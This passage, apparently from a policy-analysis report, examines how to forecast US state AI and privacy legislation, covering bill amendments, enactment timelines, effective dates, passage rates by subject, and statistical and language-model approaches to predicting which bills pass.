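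None of the six laws gives the public a new right to sue, which fits the record of privacy bills. But some AI laws do include one, such as California's law on companion chatbots. New York, Colorado and Illinois each postponed the start of at least some duties.

These cases are weak evidence of how often bills change in these ways. Six of the seven proposals led to a law, compared with only about 12 percent of AI bills in 2025, so they are far from a random sample. SB 1047 and the Colorado act are well known because businesses fought them, and legislators have more reason to change contested bills. Some of the 65 deepfake laws that MultiState counted in 2025 may have passed nearly unchanged, as Nebraska's chatbot act did. The cases also can't show why the texts changed. SB 53 followed a veto, an expert report and another year in which developers had published safety plans voluntarily, any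 of which may have influenced it.

A forecaster would want to know how often AI bills lose a major duty before passage, but the annual counts from MultiState, NCSL, FPF and NYU record whether bills passed, not how much of their text survived. Pham and colleagues compared AI bills with model bills sentence by sentence. The same technique could compare the first and last versions of one bill, but it would flag changed sentences without showing whether the changes mattered. In Nebraska, for example, deleting "develops and" from "develops and makes available" widened the set of companies covered. A similarity score would more easily detect the change to the Colorado special session's bill, which lost nearly all its text.

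Reading the texts would be more reliable. MultiState's 144 AI laws from 2025 are few enough for two people to compare the introduced and enacted versions of each, using the same columns as the table above. They would have to trace bills that began as placeholders or absorbed other bills to avoid misreading cases like Illinois and Nebraska.

### Which version a forecast concerns

The seven histories give different success rates depending on the question. For Illinois, the first AI bill is Didech's from 2025.

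| Question | Yes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Did the first bill become law under its own number? | 2 of 7 | New York, Colorado |
| Did the state enact a law on the subject? | 6 of 7 | All but Virginia |
| Was that law in force in early December 2026? | 2 of 7 | Texas, California |

Both bills that passed under their own numbers changed substantially after the legislature first approved them. Both laws now in force replaced a more demanding bill that failed. In 2024, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that Colorado's AI law would pass and still been completely wrong about what companies would have to do in 2026.

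A forecasting question that names only a bill number can mislead because the bill's subject may change or its provisions may pass in another bill. "Will SB 315 become law?" was about the wording of a loan statute in January 2025 and about AI audits in May 2026. "Will LB 1185 become law?" resolves to no, although Nebraska enacted nearly all of it. A question that names only a subject can resolve to yes even when the law differs from the bill a forecaster has read. "Will Texas pass an AI governance law in 2025?" resolves to yes, but someone who had read only HB 1709 would wrongly expect the law to require impact assessments.

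A better question specifies the duty, the companies it must cover, and whether the law must be signed or in force by a certain date. For Illinois, the question could have been "Will the state enact a law by the end of July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors?" The answer is yes, regardless of the bill's number. If the question had been whether companies would have to hire auditors by the end of 2027, the answer would be no under the enacted text.

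Each extra condition lowers the probability that a proposed duty takes effect. Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills with a particular duty, 12 become law, half of those laws keep the duty, and four in five of those take effect as enacted. (The last two figures are invented.) About five of the 100 bills would then put the duty into force, less than half the number a forecaster would expect from the 12 percent rate alone.

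Colorado's current law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, which develops the Grok models, could delay it.

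## How long enactment takes

Colorado's legislature passed its 2024 AI law 28 days after the bill's introduction, and the governor signed it nine days later. But if the law's replacement takes effect on schedule, companies will not have to comply with any version until January 2027, more than two and a half years after the signing.

Enactment time can mean the days from a bill's introduction to the governor's signature, the years from a state's first bill on a subject to its first law, or the time from signature to the date companies must comply. A forecaster who confuses these measures can be wrong by years.

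### From introduction to signature

The time to enactment varied widely across six laws, four on AI and two on privacy. Colorado's dates come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Texas's from LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), and California's from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Those for New York's RAISE Act come from *New York S 6953*, a page from the bill-tracking service PRIA. Oklahoma's come from FastDemocracy's *Data privacy; establishing consumer rights; appeal process; privacy notice; data protection assessments* (2026), and Alabama's from BillTrack50's *AL HB351* (2026).

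| Bill | Introduced | Final vote | Signed | Days to final vote | Days from vote to signature | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 10, 2024 | May 8, 2024 | May 17, 2024 | 28 | 9 | 37 |
| Alabama HB 351 | January 29, 2026 | about April 8, 2026 | April 17, 2026 | about 69 | about 9 | 78 |
| Texas HB 149 | March 14, 2025 | May 30, 2025 | June 22, 2025 | 77 | 23 | 100 |
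| California SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 13, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 249 | 16 | 265 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 27, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 77 | 190 | 267 |
| Oklahoma SB 546 | February 3, 2025 | March 16, 2026 | March 20, 2026 | 406 | 4 | 410 |

The average is 193 days, but no law in the table came within 70 days of it. The table includes only well-known bills that became law, so it can't show how long AI or privacy bills typically take. It is more useful for seeing why the times differ.

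Much of the difference comes from how long each legislature sits and what happens to unfinished bills. Colorado's bill was introduced four weeks before the session ended, so it had to pass in that time or die. The Senate passed it on May 3, and a House committee approved it the next day. On May 8, the last day of the session, the House passed it 41–22 and the Senate accepted the House's changes.

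Alabama's unfinished bills also expire at the end of the session. Its 2025 privacy bill failed near the end of the process, and the 2026 bill started again with a new number and date, so the 78 days cover only the successful attempt. Oklahoma's bill stalled late in 2025 too, but the state allows carryover, so it kept its number and original date. PRIA's *Oklahoma SB 546* (2026) lists a House committee's approval on April 24, 2025, and then no action until the full House voted on February 19, 2026. That 301-day gap is nearly three-quarters of the total. Without it, Oklahoma's bill took 109 days, not much longer than Alabama's.

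California's legislature meets for most of the year, and SB 53 used nearly all of that time. Legislators couldn't act on it until February 7, a month after its introduction. It then spent 32 days on the Senate's suspense file and nine on the Assembly's. Legislators amended it seven times, with the last amendment eight days before the final vote.

Texas legislators had much less time. The Senate suspended a rule that spaces out its votes on a bill and held two of its votes on HB 149 on May 23. The bill reached Governor Abbott on June 2, as the session ended, and he signed it on June 22, the last day he could act.

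### Governors' deadlines

A governor's review usually adds days or weeks to enactment. LegiScan's *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates* lists periods as short as three days, for bills that reach the governors of New Mexico and North Dakota during the session, and as long as 45 days in New Jersey. According to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions About Governor’s Actions on Bills*, California's governor has 12 days to act on bills that arrive well before the legislature's recess and longer for those that arrive just before it. Newsom signed SB 53 six days after receiving it.

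New York is the exception in the table. Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed* explains that the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on most bills, but the period begins only when the legislature sends the bill over. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, and the legislature sent it to Governor Hochul on December 9. She signed it on December 19, one day before her deadline. The 180 days between passage and delivery were two-thirds of the bill's total time. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), in practice she had until the end of the year to decide, and the delay gave her and the sponsors time to agree on changes.

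A New York bill that has passed both chambers but is still unsigned in October may be on a normal schedule, whereas the same delay in Colorado or Alabama would indicate a problem.

The text that will bind companies came later still, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which repeals the article of law that the RAISE Act created and replaces it with a new one. Legislators introduced it on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828* (2026). The signing came exactly a year after the original bill was introduced.

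The choice of starting date can matter as much as any deadline. PRIA dates the text of Oklahoma's bill to January 13, 2025, three weeks before FastDemocracy's date, probably because legislators can file bills before a session opens. Counting from the first version of Texas's AI act, which Capriglione filed in December 2024, gives about six months instead of 100 days. The gap is largest in Illinois, where the AI audit law took almost 18 months counting from when Senator Harmon filed the placeholder bill, but only 56 days counting from when the bill first mentioned AI.

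### From a state's first bill to its first law

Oklahoma's privacy law took much longer than 410 days if the count includes the state's earlier attempts. Representatives Josh West, a Republican, and Collin Walke, a Democrat, first proposed a comprehensive law in 2019 and began serious work with a study between sessions in 2020, according to Duball's *A long, winding road* (2026), written for IAPP. The House passed privacy bills five times. The early versions required companies to get people's consent first, which Walke now calls unrealistic. He left the legislature in 2022. West eventually settled for a text close to Virginia's. It became the first new comprehensive privacy law in any state since June 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Protections Coming Sooner Rather Than Later to the Sooner State* (2026).

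Duball counts that as seven years. OK Business Voice's *Oklahoma enacts Virginia style consumer data privacy law* (2026) counts from the bills legislators filed in 2021 and calls it a five-year effort. Both counts are defensible, so any comparison between states needs to use the same starting point, such as the first bill filed or the first bill to pass a chamber.

Walke thinks other states' laws made Oklahoma's easier to pass, because the companies he advises were already complying with those laws. If he is right, a state that first considers a privacy law in 2027 may need less time than Oklahoma did, since legislators can start from a text that businesses already know.

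Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill in 2024, but Governor Scott vetoed it. The bill also contained rules on the design of online services for children, which legislators enacted separately in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026). They then worked on a new privacy bill, S.71, without the right to sue that Scott had opposed. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026) lists more than 40 people who testified on S.71 before one House committee, including a state senator from Connecticut. The final text closely resembles Connecticut's law. Scott signed S.71 on June 16, 2026, two years after the veto.

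Vermont was the 23rd state to enact a consumer privacy law, according to LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* (2026), so 27 states do not have one.

### Why the states still waiting must count

Duball writes that most of the legislatures that passed comprehensive privacy laws needed only a couple of years of debate. That may be true, but it excludes the states that are still debating. Washington's Senate first passed a privacy bill in 2019, and one chamber in Wisconsin passed one in 2022, but neither state has a comprehensive law yet. An average that includes only states that have passed laws leaves out the slowest ones and understates how long enactment takes.

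The size of the error is easy to calculate if the count starts for every state in 2018, when California passed the first law. Since then, 22 of the other 49 states have followed.

| Method | Years after California's law |
|---|---|
| Average for the 22 states that followed | 5.6 |
| Average for all 49, if the other 27 acted in 2027 | 7.5 |
| Median for the 22 states that followed | 5.5 |
| Median for all 49 | More than 8 |

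The second row is a lower bound, because nobody expects the remaining 27 states to pass privacy laws in a single year. The median for all 49 can't be calculated until three more states pass laws, because it is the date when the 25th state follows California.

Statisticians call a case like Washington's censored, meaning that the wait is known only to be longer than the time elapsed so far. Survival analysis handles such cases by measuring the share of those still waiting that reach the event in each period. Here, that share is the annual enactment rate per state. If it stayed at the 6.5 percent of the past two years, half of the 27 states without a comprehensive privacy law would still lack one in about ten years.

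The method has to change when applied to bills, because a state without a law can try again next year, while a dead bill can no longer become law. Suppose legislators introduce 100 AI bills on the same day. In the first two months, five become law and then 55 die. Of the remaining 40, seven become law and 33 die, for a passage rate of 12 percent.

Treating the 55 dead bills as censored would imply that nearly 22 percent of all bills eventually pass, based on 5 percent passing in the first period and 17.5 percent of those still pending (7 of 40) passing in the second. That figure would be right only if the 55 bills had remained alive with the same chances as the others.

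A survival analysis of AI bills would need each bill's introduction date, end date and outcome. Action histories such as LegiScan's contain these dates, although an analyst would have to infer many deaths from the end of a session. Unlike a passage rate, the analysis would give the chance that a bill still alive on, say, April 15 becomes law, and how that chance falls as the session runs out.

### Data-breach notification laws

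Laws that require companies to tell people about stolen data are a longer example, taking 16 years to reach all 50 states. California passed the first in 2002, and it took effect in 2003. Dempsey writes in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* that Alabama passed the last in 2018 and that the state laws in effect amount to a nationwide rule. South Dakota was the 49th state, also in 2018, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification in the United States and Territories* (2021), which adds that protection still varies from state to state.

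The other 49 states took 16 years to follow California in passing a breach law, an average of about three a year. That average doesn't show whether the laws came in bunches, as privacy laws have, with 14 passed in 2023 and 2024 combined and none in 2025. A typical wait calculated in 2017 from the breach laws then on the books would also have left out the two slowest states.

Comprehensive privacy laws are spreading slightly more slowly than the breach laws did. Twenty-two states followed California in eight years, or 2.75 a year. To match the breach laws, the remaining 27 states would have to act by 2034, or almost 3.4 a year. The four laws enacted in 2026 exceeded that pace, but the average for 2025 and 2026 was two a year.

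A state's speed on one subject also seems to be a poor guide to its speed on another. Alabama, the last state to require breach notices, was the 21st to pass a comprehensive privacy law, ahead of New York, Illinois and Washington. South Dakota, the second-to-last to require breach notices, still has no comprehensive privacy law.

The larger difficulty is using breach laws as the reference class. Every state has passed one, and a forecaster who picks them for that reason has assumed that every state will pass the new kind of law too. Illinois passed its biometric privacy law in 2008, and 18 years later only two other states have a stand-alone law of that kind. In January 2010, when only Illinois and Texas had passed such laws, a forecaster could not have told from the dates alone whether they would spread to every state or only a few.

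### From signature to compliance

The next table gives the wait between signature and the date when a law's main duties begin, for the same six laws and Vermont's.

| Law | Signed | Main duties begin | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 94 |
| Texas HB 149 | June 22, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 193 |
| Oklahoma SB 546 | March 20, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 287 |
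| New York RAISE Act, as amended | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 378 |
| Alabama HB 351 | April 17, 2026 | May 1, 2027 | 379 |
| Vermont S.71 | June 16, 2026 | January 1, 2028 | 564 |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as signed | May 17, 2024 | February 1, 2026 | 625 |

Colorado's law passed the fastest of the seven and gave companies the longest notice, but it never took effect because legislators postponed and then replaced it during that period. A long delay helps companies prepare, but it also gives opponents another session or two to change the law.

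Official effective dates can be misleading. The Colorado General Assembly's page lists the 2024 act as effective on May 17, 2024, the day Governor Polis signed it, but its duties on companies were not due to start until February 2026. A database that used the May 2024 date would show the law in force for nearly two years before anyone had to comply.

According to PRIA's summary, New York's original RAISE Act took effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it became law. Hochul signed its replacement on March 27. If the summary is right, the stricter original was in force for eight days, though state leaders did not intend to enforce it.

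A bill's effective date also tends to move when the bill is delayed. Oklahoma's privacy bill was originally to take effect on January 1, 2026, which would have given businesses the rest of 2025 to prepare if it had passed early that year. By 2026 the date in the bill was July 1, and the House pushed it back to January 1, 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). West told Duball that the change only restored the grace period he had planned from the start.

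If a bill doesn't give an effective date, state law sets one, such as August 28 in Missouri, October 1 in Montana and Nevada, or 90 days after adjournment in Nebraska, according to LegiScan's list. For a technology law, though, the date in the bill is usually the one to check, and a forecaster should recheck it after each amendment.

### Projecting a full year from a July count

Midyear counts also leave out laws enacted later in the year. NYU counted 159 AI laws for 2025, of which 121 (76 percent) were enacted by July 1. If the 109 laws counted by mid-2026 are also 76 percent of the year's total, that total will be about 143.

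Laws enacted in the second half of the year come largely from a few states. By van Erven's figures, most of the states whose legislatures were still meeting in mid-August 2026 pass few of their bills, from 1.8 percent in Massachusetts to 10 percent in Ohio. California is the main exception, at 35 percent, and its governor signs most of each year's laws in September and October. New York adds laws late in the year without its legislature meeting, because bills passed in June can wait until December for a signature. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law on July 6, five days too late for NYU's July count.

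The 76 percent figure is based only on 2025, when the four states that meet only in odd-numbered years were in session until early June. Their laws raised the first-half share that year but could not do so in 2026. If the ten such laws that MultiState and FPF name are removed from both 2025 counts, the share falls to 74.5 percent and the 2026 projection rises to 146. Removing 20 laws, in case the four states passed more than the ten named, raises the projection to 150.

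Alternatively, if the second half of 2026 adds 38 laws, as the second half of 2025 did, the total will be 147.

| Assumption about the second half of 2026 | Projected AI laws in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Same share of the year's laws as in 2025 | 143 |
| Same share, without ten laws from states that did not meet in 2026 | 146 |
| Same number of laws as in 2025 | 147 |
| Same share, without 20 laws from states that did not meet in 2026 | 150 |

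Data center laws, which NYU counts separately, followed a similar pattern. States enacted 27 of 2025's 37 data center laws, or 73 percent, by July 1. If the same share holds in 2026, the 28 laws enacted by mid-year would grow to about 38 by year's end. The number of states with AI laws grows less in the second half. Of the 46 states that enacted one in 2025, 39 had done so by July 1. On that pattern, the 29 states of mid-2026 would become 34. Brennen expected California to be one of the additions.

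These figures can be checked against NYU's full-year count, due in December. To reach 143, states had to enact 34 more AI laws after July 1. California alone could have supplied many of them, since its legislature sent Newsom as many as 47 AI bills by MultiState's count, though NYU's count might differ because it may define AI bills differently. All of the adjustments above raise the projection, so 143 is more likely to be too low than too high. But even 150 would be below the 159 laws of 2025, when four more legislatures met.

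## What distinguishes the bills that pass

A passage rate is an average across a group of bills. An individual bill's chance varies with its state, sponsor, committee and subject, which a forecaster can usually learn within days of its introduction. Hearings, amendments and votes then raise or lower that chance over the following months.

### Predicting floor action at introduction

Eidelman and colleagues at FiscalNote made the largest attempt to predict the fate of state bills. They tried to identify which of about a million bills would receive floor action. They counted a bill as a success if it passed its first chamber or had a recorded floor vote. A bill that a committee approved but the chamber never took up counted as a failure.

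Legislatures differ so much that the team built separate models for each chamber, which made 100 prediction problems across the states and the District of Columbia. The models used four groups of features:

- **Sponsor:** who sponsored the bill, how many sponsors it had, their parties, whether they were in the majority, and a score for how far each sponsor's bills usually got.
- **Committee:** which committee received the bill, how often that committee sent bills on, and whether a sponsor sat on it or shared its chair's party.
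- **Bill:** the chamber, the date of introduction, and whether the bill had a companion and how far the companion had got.
- **Text:** words and short phrases from the official title and description, which together average 35 words. The full bills average about 11,000.

A forecast's accuracy should be compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome in a state. This baseline averaged 68 percent across the states. In New Jersey, where 11.5 percent of bills reached the floor, predicting that no bill would reach it would be right 88.5 percent of the time. In Colorado, predicting that every bill would reach the floor would be right about 75 percent of the time.

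| Information used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | 68% |
| Text only | 73% |
| Sponsor only | 76% |
| Committee and bill features | 81% |
| Sponsor, committee and bill features | 85% |
| All four groups | 86% |

The full model is 18 percentage points more accurate than the baseline guess, though Eidelman and colleagues describe the gain as 18 percent. The baseline guess is wrong about 32 times in 100 and the full model about 14 times, so the full model makes less than half as many errors.

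The 86 percent figure is probably too optimistic for a new session. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, training a model on nine-tenths of the bills, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every bill had been tested. Unless they divided the bills by date, a model could learn from bills filed later than the ones it was predicting, which is impossible in a real forecast.

The models also predict floor action, not enactment, and the gap between the two varies by state. In New York about 26 percent of the bills in the data reached the floor, but about 7 percent of bills became law in most sessions of the 2010s. So only about a quarter of the bills that reached the floor were enacted, partly because each house can pass its own version of a proposal but only one version can become law. In Colorado the floor action and passage rates are nearly the same, so a prediction of floor action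 is almost a prediction of enactment.

### Which features mattered

Committee and bill features, as a group, were more predictive than sponsors or text alone. Eidelman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the committee, but the group also includes companion bills, and they give no separate figure for those. Companion bills could account for much of the effect, since New York proposals introduced in both houses became law twice as often as New York proposals in general.

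The most consistently useful committee feature was whether a sponsor sat on the committee that received the bill. It ranked among the 20 most heavily weighted features in 33 jurisdictions, and in Delaware, Connecticut, Maine and South Dakota it accounted for more than 10 percent of the model's explanatory power. This doesn't prove that a seat on the committee helps a bill advance, because legislators may file their most serious proposals in the subjects their committees handle.

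Party features were less consistent. Having a sponsor in the majority party accounted for 10 percent of the explanatory power in Kentucky and 7 percent in Wisconsin, but was among the least useful features in Texas, where parties control the legislature less tightly. Having sponsors from both parties ranked among the top five features in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but below 200th in Minnesota, Pennsylvania and three other states.

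Bill text was the weakest group of predictors. It beat the baseline by 15 points or more in a few states, including Oregon, Oklahoma and Tennessee, but did worse than the baseline in New Jersey, Connecticut, Idaho and Wyoming. The phrases that predicted success often came from budget bills and commendations. Phrases about taxes often predicted failure.

Text would probably help even less in predicting which AI bills pass. A 35-word summary rarely shows whether a bill lets people sue, and that provision has been one of the main obstacles for privacy and biometric bills. The team published its study in 2018, before legislatures had considered many AI bills, so the models had little chance to learn which words mark the ones that can pass.

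### Passage rates by subject of AI bill

The most reliable rates by subject come from a Virginia Commonwealth University analysis of AI bills from 2019 through 2024, because most of those sessions had finished. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn) found that legislatures approved 142 of 888 bills, or 16 percent. Fifteen of these were adopted rather than enacted, which usually means they were resolutions. Without them, the rate is 14 percent.

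The table adds three narrower subjects. Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) covers bills on automated decisions. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collects legislation on ways to mark or detect AI-generated content. The chatbot figure is the 14 companion chatbot laws Brennen counted as of July 1, 2026, divided by the nearly 126 chatbot bills in the latest count from the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker.

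| Subject | Period | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies, task forces and oversight bodies | 2019–24 | 36 of 169 | 21% |
| Government use of AI | 2019–24 | 52 of 296 | 18% |
| Watermarking and labeling | January 2022 to January 2025 | 7 of 43 | 16% |
| Responsible use, mainly preventing discrimination | 2019–24 | 16 of 138 | 12% |
| Companion chatbots | 2026, laws to July 1 | 14 of about 126 | 11% |
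| Automated decisions | 2024 | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Private-sector use of AI | 2019–24 | 23 of 264 | 9% |

Bills about the government's own use of AI passed about twice as often as bills about private companies' use. The gap is too large to be chance, but the mix of states may explain part of it. New York introduced 128 of the 888 bills and approved only three, which lowers the rate for any subject its legislators favored. About half the bills fall into more than one category, and a bill on both government and private use counts in both.

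The watermarking figure is the least reliable as a passage rate. Fábrega and colleagues studied how lawmakers describe the technology, not how often bills pass, and they found their documents by keyword search. The 43 documents include state bills, bills in Congress and European Union texts. With so few documents, two more laws would raise the rate from 16 to 21 percent.

The chatbot rate is a minimum for 2026 because several legislatures were still meeting on July 1. It also understates how widely the idea spread. Legislators introduced chatbot bills in 37 states, and if the 14 laws came from 14 different states in that group, 38 percent of the group had passed one by midyear. A forecast of whether a particular state will act should start closer to 38 percent than to 11 percent.

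### The Brookings analysis of 2025 bills

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), published by Brookings, is the most detailed attempt to explain why AI bills pass in some states and not in others. It uses 386 bills from all fifty states, with each bill's status on October 20, 2025, and groups them into three themes: responsible governance, transparency and trust, and protection of the individual.

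The responsible governance category had the fewest bills but the most laws. Legislatures had passed 44 of its 114 bills (38.6 percent), 64 were still active, and the other six must have failed. For transparency and trust, 15.5 percent had passed and 80 percent were active. Protection of the individual had the lowest share passed and the highest share active. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills pass more easily because they mostly set up institutions and meet little ideological resistance. This explanation is plausible and fits the higher passage rates for studies and government use in the 2019–24 data.

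The size of the gap is much less certain than the ranking, because so many bills had no recorded outcome. Among decided bills, 88 percent of governance bills passed (44 of 50), compared with about 78 percent of transparency bills. These rates are too high to use as forecasts, since a tracker records a law as soon as the governor signs it, while a stalled bill can stay on the active list for months. Treating every active bill as a failure gives 38.6 percent for governance and 15.5 percent for transparency, the lowest the final rates could be.

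Many of the bills listed as active had probably already died. If each bill belongs to one theme, the published shares imply that at least 73 percent of the 386 bills were listed as active and no more than about 40 as failed. But most legislatures had adjourned by October, and in about 20 states unfinished bills from 2025 could not carry over.

An earlier count from the same team shows how misleading such a snapshot can be. In its June 2025 data, Brookings reported that 22 of 260 measures had passed, including none of 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material and none of 33 on elections. Employment ranked first, with 6 of 13 bills signed. But by November MultiState had counted 65 deepfake laws for the year, and its review found only one 2025 law on AI in employment. Different definitions may explain some of the difference, but a forecaster using the June rates would have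 expected deepfake bills to fail and employment bills to do well, nearly the opposite of what MultiState found.

### Wealth, education and party in the Brookings analysis

Denford and colleagues then looked for what states with similar results had in common, using six characteristics: income per person, success in reducing poverty, education and technical skills, business environment, the governor's party, and which party the state usually votes for.

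The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each state on whether a characteristic is present or absent and searches for combinations shared by states with the same outcome. It doesn't estimate how much each characteristic adds to a bill's chances. Among states where bills had not passed, one shared combination was high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate, and another was a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state. The method suits questions with few cases and several possible routes to the same result, but six yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 64 ways and there are only 50 states, so many combinations describe one state or none.

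One study concluded that richer and more educated states have higher failure rates for AI bills, and that states with strong business environments or more success against poverty have fewer failures. Its explanations, such as resistance from powerful technology companies, are speculative, as the paper acknowledges in several places.

The larger problem is that the outcomes analyzed overlap. Because few bills had passed or failed, the analysis used "not-passed" bills (active or failed), "not-failed" bills (active or passed) and active bills. Nearly three-quarters of the bills were active, so all three groups consist mostly of the same bills. A low level of education and skills appears as an explanation both for bills not passing and for bills not failing, which suggests that it describes states where bills were still pending.

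Legislative calendars alone could produce some of these patterns. Unfinished 2025 bills remained pending in New York, Massachusetts, California and Minnesota, which carry unfinished bills into the next year and had Democratic governors, while unfinished bills in Texas failed. The finding that a Democratic governor protects bills from failing may therefore partly reflect carryover. Denford and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis with 2026 results, which would be more informative if it left out the states that carry bills over.

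### Party control and bipartisan sponsors

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers adopted laws and individual votes from an earlier period, 2018 to 2022. States under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and states with rising unemployment or inflation were less likely. Democratic and liberal legislators were also more likely to vote for bills that protect consumers from AI. Votes on other AI bills, which mostly promoted economic development, showed no clear party pattern.

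The votes became more partisan over the period, and by the last year AI votes divided the parties more than the average vote did. But the data cover only 32 roll calls, all on bills that reached a vote, so they don't show how party affects bills that die in committee.

The effect of party on whether a bill passes seems to depend on the subject. In Brennen's 2026 count, eight of the 14 states with new chatbot laws were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight, so party predicted what a chatbot law contained better than whether a state passed one.

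Brennen found that 32 percent of AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, or 11 percent counting only primary sponsors. In the June 2025 Brookings data, only three of 260 AI bills were bipartisan. Together, these figures suggest that bipartisan bills pass far more often than others, but Brookings may have recorded only each bill's lead sponsor, and the two trackers cover different bills.

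Divided control of a legislature is a clearer obstacle. *Describing the Data*, a chapter of an online book that appears to concern health policy, covers more than 50,000 state bills. About a quarter passed where one party controlled both chambers, while nearly 90 percent failed where control was split. Bills from moderate sponsors did well in every kind of legislature.

A chamber's rules also affect how much a sponsor's party matters. In *When Process Becomes Power*, Howard and Provins (2026) broke state legislators' success into stages and found that rules help or hinder each party differently from one stage to the next. Being in the majority may therefore matter much more in committee than on the floor.

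### What events after introduction add

Forecasts of whether a bill will reach floor action become more accurate once legislators start acting on it. When Eidelman and colleagues added amendments, votes, committee decisions and other events before floor action, average accuracy rose from 86 to 94 percent. Some of these events are close to floor action already, since in many states a committee's approval usually leads to a floor vote. The 94 percent figure therefore helps in judging how quickly a forecast should change after a committee acts, but it doesn't show how well anyone can forecast in January.

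Language models show a similar pattern with AI bills. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of 99 decided bills, 38 of which had passed. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills predicted correctly. Predicting that every bill fails therefore scores only 50 percent.

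| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bill text only | 80% |
| Whether the bill is a US federal bill | 86% |
| Bill text and dated earlier events | 89% |
| Several models combined | 96% |

A rule based only on whether a bill was in Congress predicted passage better than a language model given the bill's text. Congress enacted 14 of the 558 AI bills since 2015 that Le and colleagues identified, so predicting failure for federal bills is nearly always right. The rule can't help compare state bills, though, because it makes the same prediction for all of them.

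Le and colleagues point out that the 96 percent is not good evidence of forecasting ability, because 64 percent of the bills were decided before the models were trained, and the models may have remembered the outcomes. The 89 percent has a similar weakness. When the team checked the events it had gathered for 50 policies, most came from expert analyses published after the date of the bill, and those experts may have known the outcome when they chose which events to mention. The gain also came entirely from the 36 percent of bills with any recorded events.

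Economists have run into the same problem with bills in Congress. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, describes a test in which GPT-4o predicted whether 10,000 randomly chosen bills would pass the House and the Senate. One version of the prompt instructed the model to use only information from before each bill's introduction. That instruction can't remove what the model learned in training, so the safest test is to record predictions on pending bills and wait for the outcomes.

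Le and colleagues mostly used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models may well read bills better, but their training data also run later, which makes past bills an even weaker test of them. Other researchers have simulated individual lawmakers. *Political Actor Agent* (2024), for example, compares the votes of simulated US House members with real votes. That approach is less useful for state bills, most of which die without a vote.

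### Updating by stage

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a bill will become law once it reaches a given stage by dividing the passage rate by the share of bills that get that far. This works because every bill that becomes law under its own number has to pass through each stage. On average across states, 41 percent of bills of all kinds receive floor action and about 28 percent become law, so a bill that reaches the floor in a typical state has about a 68 percent chance of becoming law (28 divided by 41).

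A separate dataset gives nearly the same result. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023) tracked 186,453 bills in 44 states from 2009 to 2018. On average, 73.4 percent of the bills that passed their first chamber also passed the second. If governors accept 95 percent of those, a bill that passes its first chamber has about a 70 percent chance of becoming law.

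States differ widely from the average. In Utah, where the session lasts seven weeks, each chamber looks closely at its own bills and passes most of the other's with little scrutiny. Massachusetts legislators meet for much longer, and the chambers bargain with each other until the last minute. In 2018 the Massachusetts Senate president held up a bill on horse racing to retaliate against the House speaker, and racing became temporarily illegal. Having a fairly long session rather than a fairly short one lowered the share of bills that passed the second chamber by about 11 percentage points. The share was about 8 to 10 points higher in states that limit how many bills members can introduce. California is an exception, with long sessions and a high share.

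Split party control of the two chambers lowered the share by only about 5 or 6 points. That small effect is hard to reconcile with the 90 percent failure rate in *Describing the Data*, unless leaders in split legislatures stop bills early when they expect the other chamber to reject them. If they do, a bill that passes one chamber of a split legislature has already overcome most of the obstacle that split control creates.

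Technology bills may not pass at the average rate. Two states enacted comprehensive privacy laws in 2022, according to IAPP's tally, which tracks how far such bills got in each state.

| Stage reached | All bills, typical state | States that enacted a privacy law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 28% | 7% (2 of 29) |
| Committee hearing | no figure | 9% (2 of 23) |
| Committee approval | no figure | 14% (2 of 14) |
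| Floor action or passage by one chamber | about 70% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Passage by both chambers | 86% in New York, 96% in Hawaii | 100% (2 of 2) |

A state's chance of enacting a privacy law that year quadrupled once a bill passed one chamber, but only to 29 percent (two of seven states). If second chambers had treated privacy bills like other bills, a result that low would have occurred only about 2 percent of the time. This is a small sample from one year, so the true figure could be much higher than 29 percent, but the result is still a reason not to apply the 70 percent figure to a bill that industries are fighting.

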